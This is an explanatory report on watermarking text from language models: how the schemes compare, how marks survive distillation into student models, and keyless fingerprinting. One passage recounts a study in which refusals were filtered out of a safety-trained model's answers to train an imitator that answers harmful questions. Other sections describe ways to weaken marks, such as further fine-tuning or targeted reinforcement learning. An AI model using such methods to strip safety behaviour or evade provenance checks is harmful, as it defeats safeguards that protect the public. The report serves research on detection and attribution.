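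Dathathri and colleagues tested detection separately on three small chat models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The models answered questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for plain explanations, at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1. The researchers used 10,000 prompts for testing and human answers to 10,000 questions as unmarked text. They set the detection threshold at the score that only 1% of the human answers exceeded. At equal length, SynthID-Text detected more marked answers than Gumbel-max. Its lead shrank at higher temperatures, which give the model more choice.

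The tests do not fully cover the needs of someone screening a distillation corpus. A false positive rate of 1% is too high for checking hundreds of thousands of traces one by one. The study also measured its rates on the human answers instead of deriving them from the key, and explanatory prose gives a model more freedom than algebra or code does.

### Claude and the other deployments

Google has published SynthID-Text as open source, and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, includes a production-grade version. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the mark is sparser in code and factual passages, where Claude has fewer free choices. The announcement doesn't include the detection rate, number of rounds or length of context.

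Anthropic has since extended the mark to older models, but its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six of them, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, may not carry the text watermark reliably when the user changes the temperature or the settings that exclude unlikely tokens. People who collect reasoning traces as training data often choose these settings themselves, as Hugging Face did when it followed DeepSeek's recommendations for R1.

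OpenAI extended its marking to text in the European Union on 5 October 2026, according to an update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Its scheme, textGrain, uses the key to remove a set fraction of each token's entropy and leaves the rest to fresh randomness. Mistral followed on 2 December. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, the watermark is on by default in its assistant, Vibe, but API and Studio customers have to opt in. Developers who generate traces through the API without opting in therefore get unmarked text.

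### TextSeal: two keys and entropy weights

Meta's TextSeal keeps Gumbel-max sampling and restores variety with a second key. At each token, the program uses the second key with probability $\alpha$ and the first key otherwise. The tester cannot tell which key produced a given token, so the test combines the scores under both:

$$s_t = (1-\alpha)\,s_t^{(1)} + \alpha\,s_t^{(2)}$$

where $s_t^{(1)}$ and $s_t^{(2)}$ are the token's ordinary Gumbel-max scores under the two keys.

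With more variety, the test needs a longer text to reach the same confidence. If the program uses the keys equally often, the test needs twice as many tokens as with one key. At TextSeal's default of $\alpha = 0.1$, it needs about 22% more than with one key.

TextSeal also changes the test. Forced tokens carry no signal but still add noise, so Sander and colleagues give each token a weight between 0.1 and 1 according to its entropy, which they estimate by running the text through a small auxiliary model. In one experiment, the median p-value without weights was about 1 in 63,000. Weights from a compressed 0.8-billion-parameter model lowered it to 1 in 1.6 million, and weights from the 27-billion-parameter model that had written the text lowered it to 1 in 160 million. The weighted test is less convenient, because the plain test doesn't require running a language model.

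With weighting, the score also no longer follows the simple Gamma distribution. TextSeal approximates the new distribution with another Gamma that has the same mean and variance, and on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages the resulting p-values were, if anything, too high. The entropy weights do not use the key, so a poor auxiliary model can weaken the test without raising its false-positive rate.

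Watermark detectors still miss many short texts. Sander and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, answer 6,000 questions in five languages. The watermarked answers averaged 150 tokens, after 240 tokens of reasoning, and TextSeal detected 63.3% of the watermarked output at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Speculative decoding and TextSeal2

Companies usually speed up text generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Suppose the draft model proposes "check", which it gave a probability of 80%, but the large model gives it only 60%. The program keeps "check" with probability 60/80, or 75%. If it rejects the word, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the draft model did. This procedure reproduces the large model's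 probabilities exactly.

A watermark makes it harder to replace a rejected draft token. The program has already used the keyed numbers to choose the draft, and that choice gives some information about the other tokens' numbers. Reusing those numbers as if they were fresh would distort the text. Dathathri and colleagues therefore describe one method that keeps the full speed but may weaken the watermark, and another that preserves the watermark but may be slower. With Gemma 2B drafting three tokens at a time for Gemma 7B, the faster method left the share of accepted drafts almost unchanged.

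TextSeal gives replacement tokens to its second key. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, found that this kind of switch lowers the total detection score. They had a small Qwen model draft eight tokens per round for Qwen3.5-9B. Each round yielded 2.74 tokens on average, so the last tokens of the rounds made up 37% of the text. When they used an independent key for those last tokens, the tokens scored 0.84 on average under the main key, below the 1.0 expected of unmarked text.

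The remedy uses the exponential clocks of Gumbel-max sampling. When the draft token's clock rings, every other clock still has time left. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the time left has the same distribution as the wait on a new clock. TextSeal2 runs one more race with these leftover times to decide where to stop accepting drafts and which token to write there. With this change, the last tokens scored 1.34, close to the 1.42 of accepted drafts, and the number of tokens per round did not fall.

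TextSeal2 also replaces the switch between two keys. It converts each key's number for a token into a normally distributed value, $G_v^{(1)}$ or $G_v^{(2)}$, and merges the two with fresh random noise $\eta_v$:

$$\tilde R_v = \Phi\left(\rho\,\frac{G_v^{(1)} + G_v^{(2)}}{\sqrt2} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta_v\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. Every token now carries the signal of both keys, and the tester no longer has to guess. The setting $\rho$ controls variety. At 1 the key determines every token, at 0 there is no watermark, and at about 0.81 the key removes half of the entropy. The mixing step comes from AutoMark, a 2026 scheme by Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev.

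Sander and colleagues compared the schemes on 200-token answers to ELI5 questions, written by Qwen3.5-9B at a temperature of 1. They set the false positive rate at 0.1%, left out entropy weights and adjusted the schemes to equal variety between answers:

| Share of marked answers detected | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
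| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

OpenAI's own method of combining textGrain with speculative decoding raised textGrain's figure to 84% but produced 5% fewer tokens per round. For a tester, the table mainly shows that detection depends on how the operator ran the model, which the text does not reveal. With ordinary decoding, four of the five schemes are within two points of one another.

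Watermarks were harder to detect in code. On answers to the 500 test problems of MBPP, a programming benchmark, AutoMark detected 59% at 256 tokens, TextSeal2 55% and SynthID-Text 50%.

### Keyrings, TextOrca and vLLM

Mistral's Keyrings restores variety by picking one of several hidden sets of keys for each request. Mistral tested between 1 and 64 sets. If the program chose evenly among 64 sets, two requests would share a set about 1 time in 64. The operator can also add AutoMark's random noise for more variety, though this weakens detection somewhat.

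The detector, TextOrca, is designed to give reliable p-values. It groups tokens by probability and weights their scores accordingly, much as TextSeal weights scores by entropy. Its formula can overstate a p-value but never understate it, so a tester doesn't need a collection of unmarked text to set the threshold. Mistral proved the method's guarantees in Lean, a proof-checking language. TextOrca also works on other Gumbel-max watermarks, and it found more marked responses in the same TextSeal outputs than TextSeal's own weighted test did.

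Mistral reports that Keyrings with TextOrca detected 91–95% of marked responses from its ML4 model at 256 tokens and a false positive rate of 0.1%. SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 detected fewer when they reduced variety by the same amount.

The vLLM project added watermarking in September 2026, so anyone who serves an open-weight model with vLLM can now mark its output. Rialland and colleagues chose Gumbel-max with two keys for it because a tournament's successive rounds are hard to run without slowing the model, though the measured difference is small. Dathathri and colleagues found that 30 rounds added 0.57% to Gemma 7B's time per token, against 0.26% for Gumbel-max. Sander and colleagues measured 0.4–1.1% for ten rounds, against at most 0.3% for TextSeal. The vLLM scheme most resembles TextSeal, so TextSeal's 81% in Meta's table is a rough guide to what vLLM users can expect from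 200 tokens.

### Why every developer's scheme comes first

DeepMind found that SynthID-Text outperformed Gumbel-max, Meta found that TextSeal outperformed SynthID-Text, and Mistral found that Keyrings outperformed every other scheme it tested. The teams could have reached these results without cheating, because each chose its own model, temperature, text length and detector, and the ranking is sensitive to all of them.

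Meta's two papers show how sensitive comparisons between TextSeal and SynthID-Text are to the test setup. The TextSeal paper concluded that TextSeal "strictly dominates" SynthID-Text, based on 400-token answers from Qwen3.5-27B at a temperature of 0.8. It scored TextSeal with entropy weights and SynthID-Text with a weighted average over its rounds. Five months later, much the same team compared them again in the TextSeal2 paper, using a smaller model, a higher temperature and no entropy weights. This time SynthID-Text led TextSeal by 89% to 81% under ordinary decoding. Sander and colleagues also found that entropy weights improved every watermark they tested with them, so part of TextSeal's earlier lead may have come from its detector.

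Comparing schemes is also difficult because teams do not always test their rivals' complete, original code. Meta wrote its own version of textGrain because OpenAI has not released the program, and Meta's tests of SynthID-Text omit the Bayesian detector that DeepMind used in its own. Differences of a few points between the leading schemes are therefore weak evidence about which is best. The approximate detection rate is much better established, because several teams independently detect around 90% of 200- to 256-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

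### Effects on quality

Human readers have found no consistent difference between marked and unmarked text. In a controlled test that supplemented the Gemini experiment, Dathathri and colleagues had raters compare marked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions. The raters found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. For TextSeal, three annotators judged each of 6,000 pairs of answers in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. The marked answer was preferred in 643 pairs and the unmarked one in 620, and the other 4,737 were ties.

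Benchmarks with checkable answers are more relevant to reasoning traces. Sander and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B on 12 of them, with up to 3,000 tokens of reasoning. At a temperature of 0.6, the average score was 70.6% both with and without the TextSeal watermark. At 1.0, it was 69.1% with the watermark and 69.3% without. Mathematics scores were slightly higher with the watermark at both temperatures.

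Sander and colleagues describe a drop of one to two points in programming scores, but their own figures show a drop of 2.4 points at the lower temperature and 2.2 at the higher. Most of it came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, where the score fell from 97.0% to 93.3% at one temperature and from 98.2% to 94.5% at the other, a difference of six tasks each time. The researchers attribute the drop to formatting. The failed answers used the Python type label `List` but left out the line that imports it, so the program could not run even though the method was sound. When they repeated some of the benchmarks with other random seeds and keys, the scores varied by as much as the differences between marked and unmarked text.

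A fixed key could explain why the same omission recurred. Answers to such tasks tend to open with the same few tokens, so the key supplies the same numbers when the model either writes the import line or goes straight to the function. Depending on the key, this may make the import more or less likely. The import's average probability over all keys is unchanged, but an operator who uses one key throughout gets the same bias in every answer, and a distillation corpus from that operator would repeat it thousands of times. The other programming results don't suggest a general harm. For example, the MBPP score was two points higher with the two-key watermark in vLLM than without it.

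In the multilingual test, GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16% more reasoning tokens with TextSeal than without it, an average of 240 compared with 207. Sander and colleagues think random sampling is the likely cause. The increase appeared in all five languages. If the count in each language were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would move in the same direction one time in 16, which is too often to rule out chance. Still, a buyer who pays for traces by the token would want the test repeated with several keys.

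Distortion-free watermarks reduce variety among answers, which affects anyone who samples many solutions to a problem and keeps the best. Sander and colleagues expect a smaller loss for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning has already left them with little entropy.

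## The case that a watermark survives in a trained model

Defenders of watermarks value radioactivity, the trace that watermarked training text leaves in a student model, because developers often publish or sell a model while keeping its training data private.

### How a student learns the key's choices

Each time the student predicts a token of the teacher's text, the training program raises the logit of the token that actually came next and lowers the others. In a simplified picture, where every short context has its own set of logits, the average change for token $v$ is

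$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,(f_v - p_v)$$

where $p_v$ is the student's probability for the token, $f_v$ is the share of cases in which the token follows that context in the corpus, and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The logit stops changing when the two are equal.

Suppose an unmarked teacher would write "check" and "recompute" equally often after a certain phrase. A green-list key that favours "recompute", with $\delta = 2$, raises that word's share in the corpus to 88%. The student's probability then moves towards 88%, although the student never had access to the key.

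Students can learn distortion-free marks in the same way. These marks preserve the model's probabilities only on average over many keys, but an operator may mark a whole corpus with one key. With plain Gumbel-max sampling, using one key means that a choice between equally likely words always comes out the same way, so the corpus might contain "recompute" every time.

The student has to learn these preferences separately for each context, because the key's numbers after one phrase are unrelated to its numbers after another. A tester therefore has to look at contexts that appeared in the marked training text, since the watermark leaves no trace in others.

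### From marked images to marked text

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, introduced the idea for image classifiers. They chose a random direction $u$ in feature space, the lists of numbers by which a network represents images, and shifted the features of every training image of one class slightly in that direction. Training builds the classifier's vector $w$ for the class from weighted sums of those features, so $w$ tilts towards $u$. The tester measures the tilt by the cosine of the angle between them:

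$$c(u, w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

If the developer used unmarked images, $u$ is a random direction unrelated to $w$, so the cosine is close to zero. With 512 features, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.044, so a cosine of 0.2 would be 4.5 standard deviations above the value expected by chance.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that language models can learn watermarks too. They wanted a watermark for open-weight models, whose users can switch off one that is added by the sampling code. In the experiment closest to ordinary distillation, a watermarked Llama 2 7B wrote 640,000 passages of 256 tokens, and the team trained an unwatermarked copy of the same model on them. This student then wrote 200-token continuations of 5,000 news excerpts, using ordinary sampling.

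| Watermark | Tokens of context | Median p-value, teacher's text | Median p-value, student's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists, $\delta = 2$ | 0 (one fixed list) | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| Green lists, $\delta = 2$ | 1 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Green lists, $\delta = 2$ | 2 | $9 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 | $10^{-75}$ | $3 \times 10^{-17}$ |
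| Gumbel-max | 3 | $5 \times 10^{-73}$ | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max | 4 | $4 \times 10^{-72}$ | 0.3 |

The students learned watermarks with short contexts well but those with longer contexts poorly, although the teacher's own text was easy to detect in every case. Longer training also helped. In a variant where the student learned green lists with two tokens of context directly from the teacher's probabilities, training five times as long lowered the median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012 (unmarked text has a median of 0.5).

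Lowering the temperature weakens an ordinary watermark but strengthens a learned one. A learned watermark is part of the student's probabilities, and a low temperature makes the student's likely tokens even more likely. For green lists with one token of context, the median p-value fell from about $10^{-6}$ at a temperature of 1 to $5 \times 10^{-9}$ when the student always generated its most likely token.

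Gu and colleagues also used the result to build an attack. They collected marked answers from Llama 2-Chat 7B, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, removed the refusals and trained another model, Alpaca-7B, on the rest. The imitator answered 71% of a set of harmful questions, none of which the original model answered. Its harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 under the original model's key. For this reason, Gu and colleagues advise against using watermarks to attribute a text to one particular model. A distillation corpus has the same problem, because traces written by a marked teacher's student may carry a faint version of the teacher's mark, and a test that pools thousands of traces could detect it.

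### Four kinds of access to a suspect model

Sander and colleagues studied the accidental case in their 2024 paper on radioactivity. In this case, a developer who is unaware of the watermark fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) on data that includes another company's watermarked text. Running the watermark test on the new model's answers works badly because most of the contexts in those answers never appeared in the watermarked text.

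A tester who has the suspect model's weights gets better results by feeding the model watermarked text from the teacher and scoring the token it predicts at each position, because that text contains the contexts in which the watermark is likely to appear.

For tests that use only the suspect model's answers, Sander and colleagues scored a token only if its preceding context also occurred in the teacher model's watermarked text. In one test, this filter lowered the p-value from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-12}$ after 75,000 scored tokens.

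Both methods need two rules against double counting. The tester scores each combination of context and token only once, as in an ordinary watermark test, and skips any context that has already appeared in the marked text in the suspect model's prompt. Without the second rule, an innocent model could score highly by copying a marked phrase from its prompt. Sander and colleagues checked this on a model trained without marked text, for which p-values should average 0.5. With both rules, the averages were 0.46 for tests using the weights and 0.42 for tests using only answers. Without the second rule, they fell to 0.053 and below $10^{-30}$, and the latter would have been extremely strong evidence against an innocent developer.

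For the main experiment, Llama-2-chat-7B wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The researchers watermarked text using green lists with $\delta = 3$ and two tokens of context. They mixed watermarked and unwatermarked pairs in different proportions and fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on each mixture.

| | Tester has the training text | Tester has only other text from the teacher |
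|---|---|---|
| Tester has the weights | $p < 10^{-30}$ with 1% marked | $p < 10^{-5}$ with 5% marked |
| Tester has only answers | $p < 10^{-10}$ with 1% marked | About 10% marked text needed |

The result for 5% is impressive because the tester had none of the text the developer used. These figures are averages over ten runs on different batches of text. The researchers trained only one student for each mixture, so they had little evidence of how much detection would vary between students trained in the same way.

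The tester may also have a large archive that contains the training text somewhere in it, as a company that logs its model's answers would. When 5% of the training data was watermarked and the tester had access to the weights, the p-value was about $10^{-6}$ if 0.1% of the archive had been used for training, and $10^{-16}$ if 5% of the archive had.

Watermarks add the most when the tester lacks the model's weights, the training text, or both. Sander and colleagues report that a tester with both can reach a p-value of $10^{-30}$ without a watermark by using membership inference, which checks whether particular texts are suspiciously easy for the model to predict. They found no working equivalent for the other three cases.

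### What makes the trace fainter

Longer contexts weaken the trace because each one occurs less often in training. Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 one-token contexts and about a billion two-token contexts. Sander and colleagues trained students on roughly 16 million tokens of fully marked text and scored 30,000 tokens of their answers. With Gumbel-max, the average p-value was $10^{-47}$ for one token of context, $10^{-18}$ for two and $10^{-2.8}$ for four. Green lists showed the same decline. The marks in the training texts were about equally easy to detect whatever the context length, so a strong test result on the text doesn't show that a student will inherit the mark.

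The developer's training method also affects how easy the watermark is to detect. In another set of tests, raising the learning rate tenfold improved the p-value from $10^{-32}$ to $10^{-58}$, and training for one pass over the data instead of three weakened it to $10^{-21}$. Q-LoRA, which saves memory by compressing the original parameters and training only a small set of added ones, left a p-value of $10^{-11}$. In general, the more closely a student fits its training text, the easier the watermark is to detect.

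The tester also needs prompts that match the subject and language of the training data. For a student trained on marked English text, English prompts gave a p-value below $10^{-50}$, while prompts in four other languages gave p-values from $10^{-7.8}$ to $10^{-2.1}$. A tester who doesn't know the subject or language can test several and combine the p-values.

### TextSeal and distilled reasoning

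The TextSeal paper reports the experiment whose training data is closest to a real distillation corpus. Sander and colleagues selected 5,000 problems from OpenR1-Math-220k that the student, Qwen2.5-3B, could not solve. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, generated solutions of up to 8,192 tokens at a temperature of 1, once with each of three watermarks (Gumbel-max, TextSeal and SynthID-Text) and once with no watermark. Each watermark used three tokens of context.

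The researchers then filtered the traces much as a developer would. They kept a trace only if it finished its reasoning, gave a boxed final answer where the problem required one, and did not repeat a 100-character passage three times or more. A program also compared each final answer with the reference answer and rejected the trace if the answer was wrong, but it let the trace through if it could not read one of the two answers. They then trained the student models on the remaining traces with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

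All four students improved greatly on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics problems, where the untrained Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.5%:

| Teacher's watermark | Traces kept | GSM8K accuracy | Accuracy with 1,991 traces each | Student's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8% | 77.7% | $10^{-24.8}$ |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | 81.0% | $10^{-35.8}$ |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | 78.8% | $10^{-13.5}$ |
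| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | 78.8% | – |

Gumbel-max lost more traces than the others because its fixed choices led the teacher into loops, and the repetition filter removed those traces. The surviving Gumbel-max traces were also shorter, at about 2,400 tokens compared with 3,300–3,500 for the others. To separate the effect of the watermark from the effect of the amount of data, the team repeated the training with 1,991 traces per student, and again with about 15.1 million characters per student. All three marks remained detectable. Gumbel-max left the strongest signal in these matched runs, so TextSeal's lead in the table came from having more usable traces.

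The accuracy figures provide no evidence that marked traces make worse training data. Small differences between the students' scores mean little, since the unmarked student's score rose by more than three points when the team removed 409 of its training traces.

To test the students, the researchers fed each one its own training traces and scored its most likely next token at every position, which gave 1.4–2.2 million distinct tokens per student. They weighted TextSeal's scores by the square root of the normalised entropy. In a comparison of weighting methods, this gave a p-value of $3.7 \times 10^{-110}$, against $2.1 \times 10^{-84}$ without weights. The paper's summary of the experiment lists a much weaker result for the TextSeal student, $10^{-35.8}$. Even the weakest figure in the table rules out chance, but $10^{-110}$ is not a reliable guide to the signal's typical strength.

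These p-values also come from the easiest case, because the tester had both the student's weights and the exact traces it was trained on. Anyone with those traces could test them for the watermark directly. The experiment shows that marked reasoning leaves a detectable signal in a student after a realistic filter, but someone investigating a competitor's model would rarely have either the weights or the traces.

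### When only the student's answers are available

Five months later, largely the same group of Meta researchers tried the harder case with the same teacher. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 students for each context length, using 24 models with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The training traces were again TextSeal-watermarked solutions to OpenR1-Math problems. The tester saw only the students' answers to 1,900 new problems, about a million tokens per student.

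Their method compares the effects that different texts would have on a small third model, the probe. The tester

1. computes how the probe's parameters would change if it trained on the suspect's answers;
2. does the same for fresh answers from the teacher under the real key and under 999 decoy keys, which the operator has never used;
3. removes the directions of change that answers from ordinary unmarked models have in common, since these reflect mathematics and writing style, not a key;
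4. ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining directions match the suspect's.

If $B$ of the $M$ decoys match at least as well as the real key, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + B}{M + 1}$$

The operator drew the real key and the decoys in the same way, so an unconnected model is no more likely to favour the real key than any one decoy. The false positive rate therefore still depends on how the key was drawn, as in a simpler watermark test. With 999 decoys, however, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. Preparing the comparison also takes a lot of computation, since the teacher has to answer 512 problems under each of 1,000 keys.

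At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the new method detected 79% of the students when the watermark used one token of context and 45% when it used three. The 2024 test that uses only answers detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The students that the new method missed were mostly ones that had failed to learn the mathematics, so they would be of little use to a developer who wanted a copy of the teacher.

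Other limits matter more for mixed corpora. With three tokens of context, detection was no better than chance when 10% or less of the traces carried the mark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate exceeded 90% only when at least three-quarters of the traces were marked. A developer who combines traces from many teachers could therefore evade this test unintentionally. Detection also depended on the questions used. At the same false positive rate, the method detected 83% of 100 students when the tester used problems from the dataset behind the training traces, but only 10% with GSM8K problems and 1% with general chat.

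### Marks designed for the student

Xu and colleagues designed antidistillation fingerprinting to make a student model learn the mark, whereas students learn ordinary watermarks by accident. They call the signal a fingerprint, but it is a planted mark with a secret key, which makes it a watermark in the usual sense.

The teacher's owner doesn't know which model a competitor will train, so a small proxy model stands in for the student. At each step, a keyed hash of the last two tokens selects a set $S$ of green tokens. The sampling program then asks which next token, if the proxy trained on it, would most increase the proxy's total probability for green tokens. An exact answer would require a costly calculation for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues approximate it by assuming that training affects all logits in a similar and independent way, which gives each token $t$ the adjustment

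$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[t \in S] - L\bigr), \qquad L = \sum_{u \in S} q_u$$

Here $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for the token, $\mathbf{1}[t \in S]$ is 1 if the token is green and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is the total probability of the green tokens. The program multiplies the adjustment by a strength $\lambda$ and adds the result to the teacher's logit.

Suppose the proxy gives "check" 50%, "recompute" 30% and "revisit" 20%, and the last two are green. Then $L$ is 0.5, and the adjustments are −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. This method barely raises absurd green words, because their $q_t$ is close to zero, whereas a green list would raise them as much as "recompute" and "revisit". It also barely adjusts forced tokens. If a red token has 99.9% of the proxy's probability and a green one has the remaining 0.1%, both adjustments are about 0.001 in size.

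The formula protects the teacher's answers only where the proxy is as certain as the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives the correct next digit in a calculation a probability of 99.9%, but the proxy splits its probability evenly between that digit and a wrong one. If the wrong digit is green and $\lambda$ is 64, the adjustment favours it by 32 units. The teacher's preference for the right digit is only about 10 units at the temperature of 0.7 used in the experiments, so the teacher writes the wrong digit. This may explain part of the method's loss of accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter teacher solved about 80% of GSM8K problems at $\lambda = 64$ and 52% at $\lambda = 256$.

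To test a suspect, the owner feeds it $n$ contexts that all end in different pairs of tokens and computes $g$, its average probability of writing a green token next. Without access to probabilities, the owner samples one token per context and uses the share that are green. An unconnected model should average $\gamma$, the green share of the vocabulary. For any higher value, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of independent quantities, gives

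$$p = \exp\left(-2n\,(g - \gamma)^2\right)$$

With 10,000 contexts, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $g = 0.52$, the exponent is $-2 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.0004 = -8$, so $p$ is about $3 \times 10^{-4}$. This bound is conservative. If $g$ is a share of sampled tokens, it is four standard deviations above $\gamma$, and the normal approximation gives a $p$ of about $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with green lists on mathematics, dialogue and code. They scored students on fresh text from the teacher, not on the training text. At equal teacher accuracy on GSM8K, the p-value was 0.01 with their method and 0.09 with green lists. In a larger comparison, they trained 100 students on text marked with each method and another 100 on unmarked text. The students came from a different model family than the proxy, and the test used only their sampled tokens. With thresholds that flagged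 none of the unmarked students, their method detected 55% of the marked ones and green lists detected 24%. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

The method improves on green lists, but both teachers in the larger comparison had to be marked so strongly that they solved only about two-thirds of the GSM8K problems. Few companies would accept this for ordinary customers, and Xu and colleagues suggest turning the mark on only for requests that look like distillation attempts. Some of a competitor's corpus would then be unmarked, and in their tests unmarked text weakened the signal. They did not compare the method with Gumbel-max or SynthID-Text, which mark every answer with little or no loss of accuracy.

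### A mark carried by scores alone

A teacher model can influence a student model without giving it any text. In one common arrangement, the student generates several answers to each problem, the teacher only scores them, and the training program reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The student generates every reasoning trace, so there is no teacher text in which to plant a token watermark.

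Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, placed the mark in the scores. They listed pairs of equally acceptable habits, such as single or double quotation marks, "Therefore" or "So", and top-down or bottom-up programming. The teacher's owner secretly picks a favourite from each pair. The teacher scores answers out of 100 for quality, and if the quality score $r_0$ is at least 60, it returns

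$$r = r_0 + 5\,c\,\phi$$

where $\phi$ is +1 or −1 depending on which habit the answer shows, and $c$ is +1 or −1 depending on which one the owner favours. The result cannot leave the range from 0 to 100. Two answers of quality 80 thus receive 85 and 75 if they differ in the marked habit, while an answer that is more than ten points better always keeps its lead.

The students picked up the preferences. When the scores marked one habit at a time, students showed the favoured alternative 6 to 65 percentage points more often than students trained on ordinary scores. In a test with four marked strategies, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from GPT-6 Astra's scores, and the preferences also appeared on six sets of problems not used in training. Marking the scores changed the students' accuracy very little.

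To decide whether a suspect learned from the marked teacher, the owner gives it $n$ problems and computes

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,c_i\,\phi_i$$

where $q_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The owner then compares $T$ with the scores of 100 related models trained without the marked feedback. All eight marked students scored higher than every reference model, and none of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold.

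This test has a weaker statistical basis than tests for token watermarks. Four two-way preferences allow only 16 possible keys, so a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked text could easily match the key by coincidence. The low error rate depends on the reference models being a fair sample of models like that. Tests that rely on stylistic habits without a planted mark have the same problem.

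### After further training

Developers usually train a student model further after distillation, and experiments have given different results on whether the watermark survives. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned their watermarked students on ordinary web text, and the watermark disappeared from the students' output. Sander and colleagues trained a student on data that was only 10% watermarked, then fine-tuned it again on conversations written by people. The p-value rose from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence of the watermark.

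The tests probably explain much of this difference. Gu and colleagues looked for the mark in short passages that the student wrote, whereas Sander and colleagues had access to the student's weights and pooled many of its predictions in favourable contexts. A mark can therefore be too faint to detect in the student's writing but still affect its token probabilities.

Chang and colleagues continued training their distilled students on unmarked reasoning traces from other subjects. For the easiest watermark, which uses one token of context, the test on answers then flagged 3% of the students at a false positive rate of 5%, no better than guessing. A test that used the weights and the original training traces flagged 92% of the same students. It flagged only 52% at the stricter rate of 0.1%, so the further training had weakened the mark in the model itself.

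Other changes did less damage. Rounding the students' parameters to eight bits or deleting 10% of them weakened the test on answers by at most three percentage points. More aggressive compression made the mark harder to detect but also ruined the students' ability to do mathematics. After reinforcement learning on unmarked problems, the test still detected every student at the 5% rate. Chang and colleagues compared the weights before and after each kind of training and found that reinforcement learning hardly moved them along the direction that distinguished marked from unmarked students. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces moved them furthest. This is a problem for testers because such fine-tuning is an ordinary next step for a developer who collects these traces.

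In *Radioactive Feedback*, fine-tuning on ordinary text eroded the marked preferences about quotation marks and connecting words, but those about problem-solving strategy were almost unchanged after 1,024 training steps. Deliberate removal worked better: Li and colleagues reduced the effect from about 15 percentage points to 7.2 by fine-tuning the large Qwen student on examples that balanced the marked strategies. Reinforcement learning aimed against the mark reduced it to 1.8.

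## The case for recognising a model without a key

Most reasoning traces in circulation carry no watermark, so a tester has no key to try. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral started marking text only in the second half of 2026, and anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can leave the watermark out. Defenders of fingerprints argue that testers don't need a key because models differ enough in wording, layout and ways of working to be told apart.

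Some of these habits are easy to spot. Rawat and colleagues counted stock phrases in 200 mathematics answers from each of several models. Every answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had numbered "Step" headings, about seven per answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote "I've got this problem" in about a sixth. A customised prompt can suppress such phrases, so the argument depends mainly on habits that are harder to see.

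### Telling machine-written text from human writing

Early keyless detectors measured how predictable a text is. Models tend to choose tokens that other models also consider likely, whereas people make more surprising choices. The simplest detector, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it, runs the text through a language model and averages the log-probability of its $n$ tokens:

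$$\bar L = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A high average probability suggests that a machine wrote the text. Clichés and famous quotations also score high, so later detectors compared the score with a baseline. DetectGPT (2023) makes many small changes to the text and measures how much they lower its probability. If a model wrote the text, nearly every change lowers it, because the original wording was already close to a local peak in probability. Changes to human writing have a less consistent effect. Binoculars (2024) uses two related models. It measures how unlikely the text is and divides that by how unlikely one model's predictions typically are under the other. This corrects for odd prompts, which make even machine-written text look unlikely.

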